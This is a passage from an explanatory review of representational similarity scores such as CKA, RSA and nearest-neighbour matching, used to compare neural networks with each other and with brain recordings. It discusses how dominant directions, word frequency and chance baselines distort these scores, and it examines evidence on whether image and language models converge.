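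This is a fairly strong argument against using linear predictivity to show that two systems behave alike. The exact order of the scores is less certain. The 19 networks included untrained ones, which behave very differently from the rest, and the correlations might be lower among trained networks alone. Bo and colleagues say they tested mainly coarse differences, and that a different way of reading answers from the activations could change the results.

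### Rankings against the brain

No comparable test exists for brains, because nobody knows in advance which network is most like a brain. Researchers can still check whether different scores rank the networks in the same order. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) made this check using recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, and two sets of brain recordings from non-human primates. The scores disagreed about which networks were closest to the recordings, and about whether the networks were closer than two baselines, which were altered versions of the recordings.

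Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, examined a much larger collection of results. Most came from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares image networks with primate brain recordings and behaviour. For the 80 networks with results on all 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Some neural and behavioural measures correlated negatively.

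Brain-Score's overall ranking averages a network's neural and behavioural scores. When Ahlert and colleagues analysed it, the top two networks were a convolutional vision transformer and a version of ResNeXt, which ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural scores. The ranking also depends on the method of averaging. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each network's ranks instead of its scores, the new order correlated with the official one at just 0.47.

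Some of this disagreement arises because the 69 measures use different brain regions, species and tasks, as well as different formulas. A network could match early visual cortex well without making human-like mistakes, for example. Noise in the measures lowers the correlations further. Still, measures of the same general kind don't always agree. In a comparison of 42 networks, success at predicting people's odd-one-out choices correlated more strongly with matching early visual cortex than with the other behavioural measures.

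### When the scores agree

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla divided the cortex into 360 regions and compared each with every layer of their network models. Pearson-based and Spearman-based RSA gave almost the same results across these regions, and CKA gave similar ones. The choice among these scores therefore matters fairly little to claims about which regions match networks well.

But the three methods agree here about regions, which are much easier to tell apart than models. Some regions respond to photographs similarly from person to person, and others hardly respond consistently at all. In Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla's data, a region's similarity across people accounted for 94% of the variation in how well it matched the vision models. A region with no consistent response to the pictures will score low on any measure, so the three methods could produce nearly the same map and still rank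 the models differently.

In another example of a stable result, *Universal dimensions of visual representation* found that the dimensions image networks share are also the ones most similar to brain activity. The pattern was much the same with ridge regression, unpenalised regression and one-to-one matching of dimensions, and it held in each network and each person. These methods all map one system onto another, so the result doesn't show that RSA or CKA would give the same pattern.

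The scores are certain to agree only at the top of the scale. If CKA is 1, each system is an exact linear function of the other, and RSA and nearest-neighbour scores that use Euclidean distances must also be 1. Below 1, scores with similar mathematics are more likely to agree. Bo and colleagues found that scores based on tables of relations among stimuli gave similar results, while scores that match each unit separately formed another cluster.

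*Contravariance Theory* argues that the choice of score should matter little for networks that solve a hard task with no units to spare. Its main theorem assumes that one network's activations are a linear remix of another's at two successive layers, and that the task uses every unit in the earlier layer. The units of the earlier layer must then match one to one, because the networks apply a non-linear step to each unit separately between the layers. If the two networks had mixed their features differently before this step, no linear remix could make them match after it. Another version of the theorem covers approximate matches.

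The theorem gives a good reason to expect convergence under its conditions, but real networks often have more units than they need. The theorem also allows matched units to differ in strength if the network uses ReLU, a common non-linear step that sets negative values to zero. Systems A and B in the four-object example match unit by unit in this sense, but their CKA is only 0.47. So even when the theorem's conditions hold, linear predictivity can agree with unit-by-unit matching without either agreeing with CKA.

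*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested how well different scores recover known groupings, such as families of image networks and areas of human visual cortex. The scores ranked in a consistent order in both settings, so their disagreement isn't random. Combining the scores worked better than using any one alone, which suggests that each captures real structure that the others miss.

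### Which disagreements matter

Some disagreements are harmless because the scores measure different things. Williams explains in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that a high regression score means one system has the information needed to reconstruct the other's responses, while a high geometric score means both organise their information in the same way. A network can easily have the information without organising it the same way, in which case high linear predictivity and low CKA are both correct.

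Two networks can give the same answers from different internal arrangements. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that pairs of representations with similarity close to 1 almost always supported nearly equal accuracy, but so did many pairs with low similarity. It is more worrying when two networks give different answers and a score shows no difference between them at any layer. Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that the representations of such networks must differ at some layer, unless the difference arises in the final classification step. Otherwise, the score is missing something that affects behaviour. CKA had this kind of fault when it did not register the deleted directions in BERT until accuracy had dropped by 17 points.

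Disagreement between scores can also undermine a published claim, such as the claim that better networks are more brain-like, particularly if it doesn't specify the kind of similarity. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, networks that classify images more accurately tend to get higher Brain-Scores, though the trend levels off at high accuracy. But RSA studies found that neither a network's size nor its design significantly improved its match with people's similarity judgements, and another found that more complex networks matched brain activity less well. These studies also used different human data, so the choice of score may not explain the conflict. Running both scores on the same networks and recordings would settle whether it does. Until then, it is safer to claim only that more accurate networks tend to get higher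 Brain-Scores, up to a point.

Williams recommends reporting several scores. This helps if researchers decide in advance what each would show, but otherwise it lets them pick the score that favours their conclusion. Ding and colleagues similarly worry that researchers have too much freedom in choosing a measure.

The problem is worse for claims about shared concepts, because they rarely determine which score to use. Sharing the concept DOG doesn't by definition require, or rule out requiring, that animacy account for as much variance in a network as in a brain. RSA and CKA penalise a difference in that variance, while linear predictivity mostly ignores it. Inferring a shared concept from one of these scores requires a separate argument that the differences the score ignores don't matter to having the concept.

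## Can a few strong directions, or word frequency, produce a high score?

Two systems can get a high CKA or RSA score even if most of what they represent differs, when they share a direction that carries far more variance than the others. That direction might separate animals from vehicles, but it might also separate common words from rare ones, or a few odd pictures from the rest.

### How CKA weights strong directions

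Principal component analysis splits a representation into directions at right angles to one another. The first is the direction along which the stimuli vary most, the second carries the most of the remaining variance, and so on. The variance along each direction is its eigenvalue. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write linear CKA in these terms:

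CKA(X, Y) = Σ λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i in system X, μⱼ is the variance along direction j in system Y, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the stimuli's positions along those two directions. A direction that both systems share exactly, with the same variance λ, adds λ² to the numerator. A shared direction with ten times the variance of another therefore adds a hundred times as much.

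Suppose two systems share one direction of variance 10, and each also has 20 directions of variance 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other. The shared direction adds 10 × 10 = 100 to the numerator of CKA. Each system's squared variances add up to 100 + 20 = 120, which is the denominator here. CKA is therefore 100/120, or 0.83, even though two thirds of each system's variance (20 of 30) is unrelated to the other system. If the shared direction had a variance of 1 like the rest, CKA would be only 1/21, or 0.05.

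Other scores give very different values for the same two systems:

| Score | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.83 | Each direction counts by its variance squared |
| RSA (Pearson's correlation of squared distances) | 0.83 | The strong direction causes most of the variation in distance |
| Linear predictivity (R² over all units) | 0.33 | The shared direction carries 10 of the 30 units of variance |
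| CCA (average squared correlation) | 0.05 | One of 21 directions matches, and all count equally |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10, 1,000 stimuli) | Below 0.1 | The closest neighbours must also be close on the 20 weak directions |

The entries for RSA and nearest neighbours assume that the values along each direction are normally distributed. With few stimuli, chance correlations would raise several of these scores.

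When linear predictivity is measured as the median correlation over units, it also depends on how the directions are spread across the units. If every unit mixes the strong and weak directions in the same proportions, the other system predicts a third of each unit's variance, giving a correlation of 0.58. If each direction has its own unit, the correlation is 1 for one unit and 0 for the other 20, so the median is 0.

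*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* tested the squared weighting on five sets of recordings from non-human primates. It replaced one principal component at a time with random noise of the same variance, then compared the altered recordings with the originals. CKA fell roughly in proportion to the square of the component's variance, as expected from the formula. In the example above, scrambling one of the weak directions would lower CKA by 1/120, or about 0.008.

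A second experiment started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to real recordings. When CKA was the target, the artificial data matched the strongest component early and the weaker ones only when the score was already high. In one set of recordings, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. A decoder could identify the attended feature from the real recordings, but it was less accurate on artificial data whose CKA with those recordings was close to 1. So data can score almost perfectly and still lack information that the animal needed for its task. The artificial data was made only to maximise the score, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary networks have the same fault.

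*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) derives a similar result from the distances between stimuli. If one system's squared distances equal the other's plus random differences a third as large as the overall spread of the squared distances, CKA is still about 0.95 when there are many stimuli. A wide gap between animals and vehicles increases that spread, which makes CKA less sensitive to differences in how the two systems arrange the animals.

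### A few unusual stimuli

A few stimuli can create a dominant direction. Two systems that have only the 20 unrelated directions have a CKA of 0. If we move the same 1% of the stimuli 32 units in a new direction in both systems, which is about seven times a stimulus's typical distance from the centre, the new direction has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 32², or about 10. CKA then rises to 0.83, although the other 99% of the stimuli are still arranged completely differently in the two systems.

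Nguyen and colleagues found something close to this in real image networks. Very deep or wide networks often contain long blocks of consecutive layers with very high CKA. In these layers, most pictures had small values on the first principal component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. In one training run of a 164-layer network, these dominant pictures all had blue backgrounds. In another run, which began from a different random start, they had white backgrounds. Plain blue images activated the network from the first run even more strongly than the photographs did.

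When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant pictures, the block of similar layers disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. This is strong evidence that a few pictures caused the high scores between those layers, but not that the same thing happens in comparisons with brains. Researchers could easily check that by dropping the most extreme stimuli and recomputing the score.

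Unusual stimuli can also lower CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of points with a copy in which they had shifted some of the points together in one direction. As the shift grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/q × √d

Here ρ is the share of points that stay in place, m is their average position, and q is the average squared distance of all the original points from the centre. The effective number of dimensions, d, is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. It is 30²/120, or 7.5, for each system in the first example. The formula also applies to a single outlier, because moving one point away from the rest has the same effect as moving the rest away from it. With 10,000 points, the first factor is then about 1/10,000, so one sufficiently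 distant point can bring CKA close to 0.

Davari and colleagues took a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes and moved one group of its representations further away without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90% accuracy. *Contravariance Theory* proves a related result, that two networks can compute the same function, with layers that are exact linear transformations of each other, and still have a CKA arbitrarily close to 0.

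Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to keep its original outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% at first, 85.4% after they made the first and last layers as similar as possible, 85.5% after they made all the layers similar, and 85.4% after they made them all dissimilar. They could also make a chart of the scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot with little loss of accuracy. In the network with similar layers, the representations of a group of pictures from one class had moved far from the others, although the training did not specify this.

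They caution that such changes may not occur in many applications, and say they are not questioning linear CKA in general. Their result is still a problem for treating CKA as a measure of how a network works, because the score changed greatly while the network's behaviour barely changed.

### Word frequency and outsized dimensions

Word frequency can affect both the length and the direction of an embedding. Training adjusts a word's embedding each time the word occurs in the text, so common words get many more adjustments than rare ones. This can make embeddings differ in length for reasons unrelated to meaning. Cosine similarity removes differences in length, but a direction that separates common words from rare ones still affects it. If that direction is strong, "dog" would be nearer to "house" than to "wombat" because "dog" and "house" are both common, even though "dog" is closer in meaning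 to "wombat".

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) proposed correcting word embeddings by subtracting the average embedding from each word's embedding, then removing the few directions with the most variance. According to *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), they did this because the top directions encode word frequency, which arguably has nothing to do with a word's meaning. The corrected embeddings consistently did better than the originals on tests of word similarity, categories and analogies in several languages.

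Newer language models give a word a different embedding in each sentence, and a few dimensions can dominate these embeddings. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four such models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words was 0.98, and one of the 768 dimensions contributed more than 99% of it.

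In XLNet's last layer, one dimension largely determined which words seemed alike. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest dimension and checked how well the new similarities accounted for the old ones. They accounted for only 3% of the variance, compared with 99.8% for the older word2vec embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. A dimension with a large but constant value would not explain XLNet's result, because it would make all words look alike without much affecting which pairs are most similar.

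These large dimensions affected the models' behaviour much less than they affected similarity scores. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant dimensions of the last layer to zero, the word predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed. The gap between the effect on similarity and the effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. The dimensions responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in a text.

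Timkey and van Schijndel then compared the models with human similarity ratings for 4,577 pairs of words, before and after correction. Standardisation, which gives every dimension an average of 0 and the same spread, worked best. It improved the match at every layer except the early layers of BERT. The last layers matched poorly before standardisation, but afterwards they did about as well as the middle ones. Removing the top seven components generally helped too, but the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched poorly.

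In these tests, the dominant structure had hidden a match with people. Word frequency can create a false match only if it also affects the human data. This is unlikely to be a serious problem with similarity ratings, since people comparing a dog and a house can ignore that both words are common. It is a greater risk with reading times or brain recordings, because people process common words faster than rare ones. Sentence length and timing can cause a similar problem in brain recordings of people reading or listening. Two language models can also match each other partly because both encode frequency.

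### Coarse and fine detail in pictures

Images pose a similar problem with spatial frequency, which is how finely light and dark alternate across an image. Low spatial frequencies carry the broad layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high ones carry edges and texture. In natural photographs, most of the variation in brightness is at low frequencies. If one coarse direction has nine times the variance of a fine one in both systems, CKA gives it 81 times the weight. A dog on a beach and a boat on a beach might then have similar representations in a network and in early visual cortex simply because of the sand and sky.

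In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested a broader version of this concern, that similarity between the images themselves affects the score. They made two scrambled copies of a trained image network by adding large random noise to all its weights. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the two scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a copy with further training scored only 0.95, although they should have had much more in common. Davari and colleagues similarly found high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network, an untrained one and one trained on random labels, although these layers detected very different visual features.

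Cui and colleagues corrected for this by regression. They made a table of similarities from the pixels alone, found the multiple of it that best fitted each network's table, and subtracted that multiple from the network's table. Comparing the remainders gave 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the expected order.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether each of 50 trained networks was significantly more similar to a network trained on other pictures than scrambled networks were to one another. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA detected none or 28% of the 50 pairs, depending on the scrambling method, while CKA corrected for pixel similarity detected all of them. From the fifth block on, neither version detected more than 4%. This limitation is important because claims about concepts usually concern late layers. Cui and colleagues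 suggest that the effect of the pixels on deep layers may not be simple enough to subtract. They also corrected for pixel similarity as a whole, not for spatial frequency in particular, and didn't compare the networks with human data.

### Should researchers remove a dominant direction?

Removing the top components is the simplest remedy, but the researcher has to choose how many to remove. In the example with a CKA of 0.83, removing one component lowers the score to 0. Whitening keeps all the directions but rescales them to the same variance, which would lower the score to 0.05. But whitening also amplifies weak directions that may be mostly noise, and it brings back the problem that Kornblith and colleagues found in CCA when layers have more units than there are stimuli.

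Regression is more selective because it removes only a named property. A researcher could use it for word frequency by making a table of how much each pair of words differs in frequency. But regression can remove too much. Animals often look more like other animals than like vehicles, so removing visual similarity may also remove some real agreement about categories.

A dominant direction may itself be conceptually important. Animacy, for example, strongly organises both recordings from inferior temporal cortex and people's similarity judgements. The brain region that language models matched best in Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla's data also responds selectively to animate content. If the direction of variance 10 in the example is animacy, the two systems share their most important distinction, and removing it as a nuisance would discard the best evidence that they share a concept.

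This is a good reason not to remove dominant directions automatically, but the evidence then supports only a claim about animacy. In Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla's data, the match with language models was already present in the first layer, and its strength there predicted the level it reached later (a correlation of 0.97). They suggest that such matches may come from fairly coarse content, closer to a list of the things in the scene than to an understanding of the whole sentence.

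A researcher who wants to know whether two systems share the concept DOG should therefore also compute the score on animals alone, where the gap between animals and vehicles cannot contribute. In the example, that score would be close to 0, because animals differ from one another only in the 20 unrelated directions.

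## How much agreement is left once chance is subtracted?

When a researcher compares many units on few stimuli, two systems can get a high CKA score without sharing any direction. The chance baseline is the score that two unrelated systems get with a given number of stimuli and dimensions, and for CKA it can be far above zero.

### Why unrelated systems score above zero

Suppose two unrelated systems each respond to n stimuli with d independent random numbers per stimulus, which have mean 0 and variance 1. In each system's table of inner products, a diagonal cell is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. Each off-diagonal cell is a sum of d independent products with mean 0 and variance 1, so these cells average 0 and their squares average d.

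In the numerator of CKA, the n diagonal cells contribute about d × d each, or nd² in total. The other products mostly cancel out because the systems are unrelated. In the denominator, the squared cells of each table add up to about nd² for the diagonal and n²d for the rest. So:

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 stimuli, this is 4,096/5,120, or 0.80. The table gives the baseline for other sizes.

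| Dimensions in each system | 100 stimuli | 1,024 stimuli | 16,384 stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 768 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

This score comes entirely from the diagonal. Every stimulus matches itself in both systems, which is no evidence that the systems arrange the stimuli alike. RSA leaves the diagonal out, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that RSA's baseline stays near zero for random data of any width. Procrustes distance has the same problem as CKA.

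A high chance baseline also makes real differences in similarity look small. In the random-data example, let b be the baseline and c the CKA that the two systems would have with unlimited stimuli. The expected score is then about b + (1 − b)c. If b is 0.80, two unrelated systems score 0.80 and two systems with a true CKA of 0.25 score 0.85. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed set of stimuli, the score of two partly related systems approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

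Real networks usually have lower baselines than random data of the same width, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average CKA over all random pairings of the stimuli:

average CKA by chance = √(p × q) / (n − 1)

Here p and q are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two systems, measured on the test stimuli. For random data with 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 stimuli, both are about 819, so the baseline is again 0.80. If a layer of 4,096 units and the other system each had an effective dimension of only 50, the baseline would be 0.05.

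A dominant direction therefore lowers the chance baseline. The two systems that had a CKA of 0.83 because of one strong shared direction had an effective dimension of 7.5, so with 1,000 stimuli their baseline is below 0.01, and subtracting it would leave their score almost unchanged. Correcting for chance only addresses the concern that the systems may be unrelated, and these two are related, though along only one direction.

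The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a much simpler baseline. If two systems are unrelated, each of a stimulus's k nearest neighbours in one system has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest in the other, where n is the number of stimuli. The expected score is therefore also k/(n − 1), however many dimensions the systems have. With k = 10 and 1,024 stimuli, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Linear predictivity also has a baseline near zero for a single layer, since weights fitted to unrelated data do not predict responses to held-out stimuli.

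### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, one remedy is to remove it. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy et al., 2024) proposes a debiased CKA, which sets the diagonal of both tables to zero and adjusts the sums so that the average score over random pairings is exactly 0. Individual scores can then be slightly negative.

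The correction is large for the four objects in the earlier example. Systems A and B had a CKA of 0.47, but the chance formula gives an average of 0.49 for random pairings, so A and B match slightly less well than expected by chance. Their debiased CKA is −0.04.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun and colleagues, 2025) offers another correction, which Gröger and colleagues describe as correcting for dependence among the units (the columns of the data). In their simulations, the corrected score averaged zero for unrelated systems, with a lot of scatter, but stayed close to its maximum for systems that shared only part of their signal. The simulated columns were independent, so this was not the situation Chun and colleagues designed the correction for.

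### The best of many layers

Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 scores, one for each pair of layers, and many papers report only the highest. Chance scores vary around their average, so the highest of many tends to be well above it. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 4 is on average about 1 standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 768 is about 3 above. Deeper networks can therefore get higher scores just because they have more pairs of layers. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller than it would be with 768 independent draws but doesn't remove it.

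This matters more when there are fewer stimuli. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, the standard deviation of debiased CKA over random pairings of n stimuli is √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.0014 for 1,024 stimuli and 0.03 for 50. Picking the best of 768 independent scores would therefore add only about 0.004 with 1,024 stimuli, but about 0.09 with 50.

Layers differ in effective dimension, so their baselines under ordinary CKA differ too. A search for the highest score therefore favours layers with high baselines, even if they match the other network no better than the rest. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated networks with eight times as many dimensions as stimuli, and the highest CKA was clearly larger for networks of 128 layers than for networks of 2.

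A researcher can avoid the first of these effects by choosing the layer on one group of stimuli and scoring it on another, as Mehta and Bonner did. If the score is CKA, the researcher still has to subtract the chosen layer's own baseline from it.

### Permutation calibration

Formulas for the baseline depend on the score and on how the researcher prepares the data. Gröger and colleagues propose a method that works for any score, by measuring what the same analysis gives when the stimuli no longer correspond:

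1. Compute the score as usual. If the reported result will be the highest over all pairs of layers, compute that.
2. Shuffle the order of the stimuli in one system, so that the response to the dog in one system is paired with, say, the response to the lorry in the other. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers.
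4. Do this at least 200 times with different shuffles.
5. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold, τ.
6. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

A perfect score is still 1 after the correction. A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.25. The p-value is the share of all scores, real and shuffled, that are at least as high as the real one. With 500 shuffles, it cannot be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002.

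Shuffling removes only the correspondence between the two systems. Each system keeps its internal distances, width and dominant directions, so the shuffled scores fairly estimate what unrelated systems of the same shape would get. In simulations with 128 to 4,096 stimuli and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, the calibrated scores of unrelated systems stayed at zero, and the false positive rate was at or below the intended 5%. For CKA, the results closely matched those of the debiased formula. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still inflates the result, so every shuffle has to include the search for the highest-scoring pair.

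The method assumes that any stimulus could equally well have been paired with any other. This assumption fails for grouped stimuli, such as several frames from each of a hundred films. Frames from one film resemble each other in almost any system, so the researcher has to shuffle whole films rather than single frames.

Calibrating a similarity score against chance tests only whether two systems' representations are related at all. Two networks that both place pictures with blue backgrounds together will score above chance, and so will two language models that both separate common words from rare ones. The calibrated score doesn't distinguish these cases from agreement about meaning.

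### Are image and language models converging?

The clearest test of these corrections is Huh and colleagues' claim that neural networks are converging on one representation of reality. They call it the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. On this view, images and texts are different shadows of the same world, and networks recover more of that world as they become more capable.

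Huh and colleagues' main evidence was the nearest-neighbour test on 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, in which they recorded the highest score over all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, even though the language models had learned from text alone. Koepke and colleagues report that Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA.

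The agreement itself was low. Koepke and colleagues reran the test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got a score of 0.135, meaning that a picture and its caption shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. This is well above the chance baseline of 0.01, but *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the idealised learners in the hypothesis would agree on every distance. The case for convergence therefore rests mainly on the upward trend.

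Gröger and colleagues tested whether the trend remains after calibration. They used the same 1,024 pairs of images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models, 204 combinations in all. The ratio of dimensions to stimuli ranged from 0.19 to 8, so some comparisons had far higher CKA baselines than others. For each score, they computed the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with the vision models, before and after calibration.

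| Score | Correlation with language ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (turned into a similarity) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from 48 of the combinations because that score takes longer to calibrate. The pattern for videos and their descriptions was similar to the one for images and captions.

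They conclude that much of the apparent convergence in CKA came from comparing wider and deeper models. They think the models still increasingly agree about which items are close to which, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations among things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because two systems that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on all distances.

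All 204 combinations scored significantly above chance with both CKA and nearest neighbours, so calibration did not show that the models are unrelated. The correlation of 0.45 is also above zero, but its reliability is hard to judge because the 204 combinations involve only 12 language models.

Gröger and colleagues also argue that the models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA with a kernel that falls off so quickly with distance that only very close pairs count. At the narrowest setting, the raw scores were near 1, but for most combinations they were no higher than chance alone would produce.

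The kernel in this test may have been too narrow to detect agreement. It gives two items at distance r a similarity of exp(−r²/0.02). In Koepke and colleagues' data, a picture and its nearest neighbour had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in DINOv2, so r² is 0.40 for vectors of length 1. The kernel's value for such a pair is about two billionths. If Gröger and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1, as Huh and colleagues did, even nearest neighbours had similarities close to zero, which left little to compare except each item with itself. With wider kernels, the agreement was significant.

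### How local is the surviving agreement?

The ten nearest neighbours of a picture among 1,024 are about the closest 1%. If the collection is varied and contains only a dozen animals, a dog's ten nearest neighbours could be nearly all the other animals, and two systems could agree on them even if they agreed only on which pictures show animals.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding more candidate neighbours. They still looked up neighbours for only the original 1,024 items, but searched first among one million Wikipedia pairs and then among 15 million pairs from another collection. They removed near-duplicates, which would otherwise count as easy matches. The agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1.

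A larger collection gives both models closer neighbours. With a million items, the average similarity of a picture to its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and that of a caption rose from 0.50 to 0.76. But the two models' neighbours are close in different ways, so they don't match. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, for which the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

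Only the agreement between vision and language models collapsed as the collection grew. Two language models of different sizes, or two different vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with millions of items. The agreement between vision and language was stable when k grew with the collection, at k = n/100. With a million items, the score then measures how much the two models agree on each item's 10,000 nearest neighbors.

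On this evidence, Koepke and colleagues reinterpret the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found after calibration as agreement about broad categories, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is almost exactly n/100. The trend with language ability also depends on the number of neighbours, k, relative to the number of items, n. With a million items, it disappeared at k = 10 and came back at k = n/100.

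A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance baseline for ten neighbours among 15 million. But most of the matches Koepke and colleagues looked at in the large collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently, so the score is weak evidence of fine-grained agreement.

*From Plato to Aristotle* repeated the experiment with other images and captions, using 15 combinations of vision and language models. The median score at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 items to 0.0085 with 16,384. A tenfold increase in items lowers the chance baseline by a factor of 10. It lowered the typical score by a factor of 3.7 for a vision model paired with a language model, and by 1.6 for two vision models. The score hardly fell for copies of one language model with different random starts.

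The paper attributes at least part of the collapse to the change of scale, because ten neighbours in a larger collection cover a smaller distance. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' account, since in both, vision and language models agree much less at the finer scale. The effect of scale does mean that researchers should compare nearest-neighbour scores from collections of different sizes only when the ratio of k to n is the same.

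It is less certain whether the shared structure is only coarse. Koepke and colleagues ran a further test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, using captions of up to 500 words that another AI model had written for each photograph. They applied RSA to all the photographs together, then to each class separately. As a standard, they used the agreement between two vision models, the most one could reasonably expect. Vision and language models reached 51–58% of this standard over all the photographs and 77–85% within classes, where broad categories cannot raise the score.

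The second figure suggests that the two kinds of model share more than broad categories, since it would be near zero if they disagreed about everything within a class. The long captions probably help, because they mention details such as pose and background that a short Wikipedia caption leaves out. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words, and the match remained below the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues infer that both kinds of model represent the fine detail consistently but organise it differently, so the remaining gap is not due to missing information.

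Another analysis reduced both kinds of model to their strongest directions before computing RSA. Agreement was highest, at 0.75, with only the top three directions, and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. Adding the weaker directions kept bringing each model closer to its own full representation, so they were not just noise.

The evidence supports Koepke and colleagues' reading of the nearest-neighbour result better than Gröger and colleagues'. At k = 10 and n = 1,024, the score can't distinguish agreement about dogs from agreement about animals, and it drops sharply at finer scales. But the ImageNet result suggests that the models also agree a fair amount within categories when the captions are detailed.

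The trend may not continue either. Koepke and colleagues added many newer language models, for a total of 55. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' agreement with vision models levelled off instead of following the line fitted to the older ones. The trend partly continued when they used two tests closer to plain text prediction. They used only DINOv2 vision models here, so a better vision model might raise the limit.

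### Disputes over what converges

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading, because nearest-neighbour scores and CKA differ in two ways. Nearest-neighbour scores use only close pairs and count only which items are related, while CKA uses all pairs and depends on how strongly they are related. Separating these two differences requires a score that covers the whole collection but ignores distances.

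You et al. used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, like the shortest road network that joins every town in a country. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of them that two systems have in common. On the same 204 combinations of models, agreement on this score remained after calibration and rose with model size, much as it did for the nearest-neighbour score. You et al. conclude that agreement about which items are related extends to the whole collection.

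They then put the two sets of distances on a common scale and made both scores stricter by giving less weight to shared links whose lengths differ between the systems. At the mildest setting, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.91, and the scores kept 83–86% of their original value. At the next setting, the same difference reduces the weight to 0.39, and the scores kept 35–39%. At the third, it reduces the weight to almost zero, and the scores kept less than 6%. The scores also rose less steeply with model size as the setting became stricter.

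This is better evidence about distances than the narrow kernel because it uses only pairs that both systems treat as related. The disagreement seems moderate. A weight of about 0.39 at the middle setting is what you would get if the lengths of shared links typically differed by about 10%.

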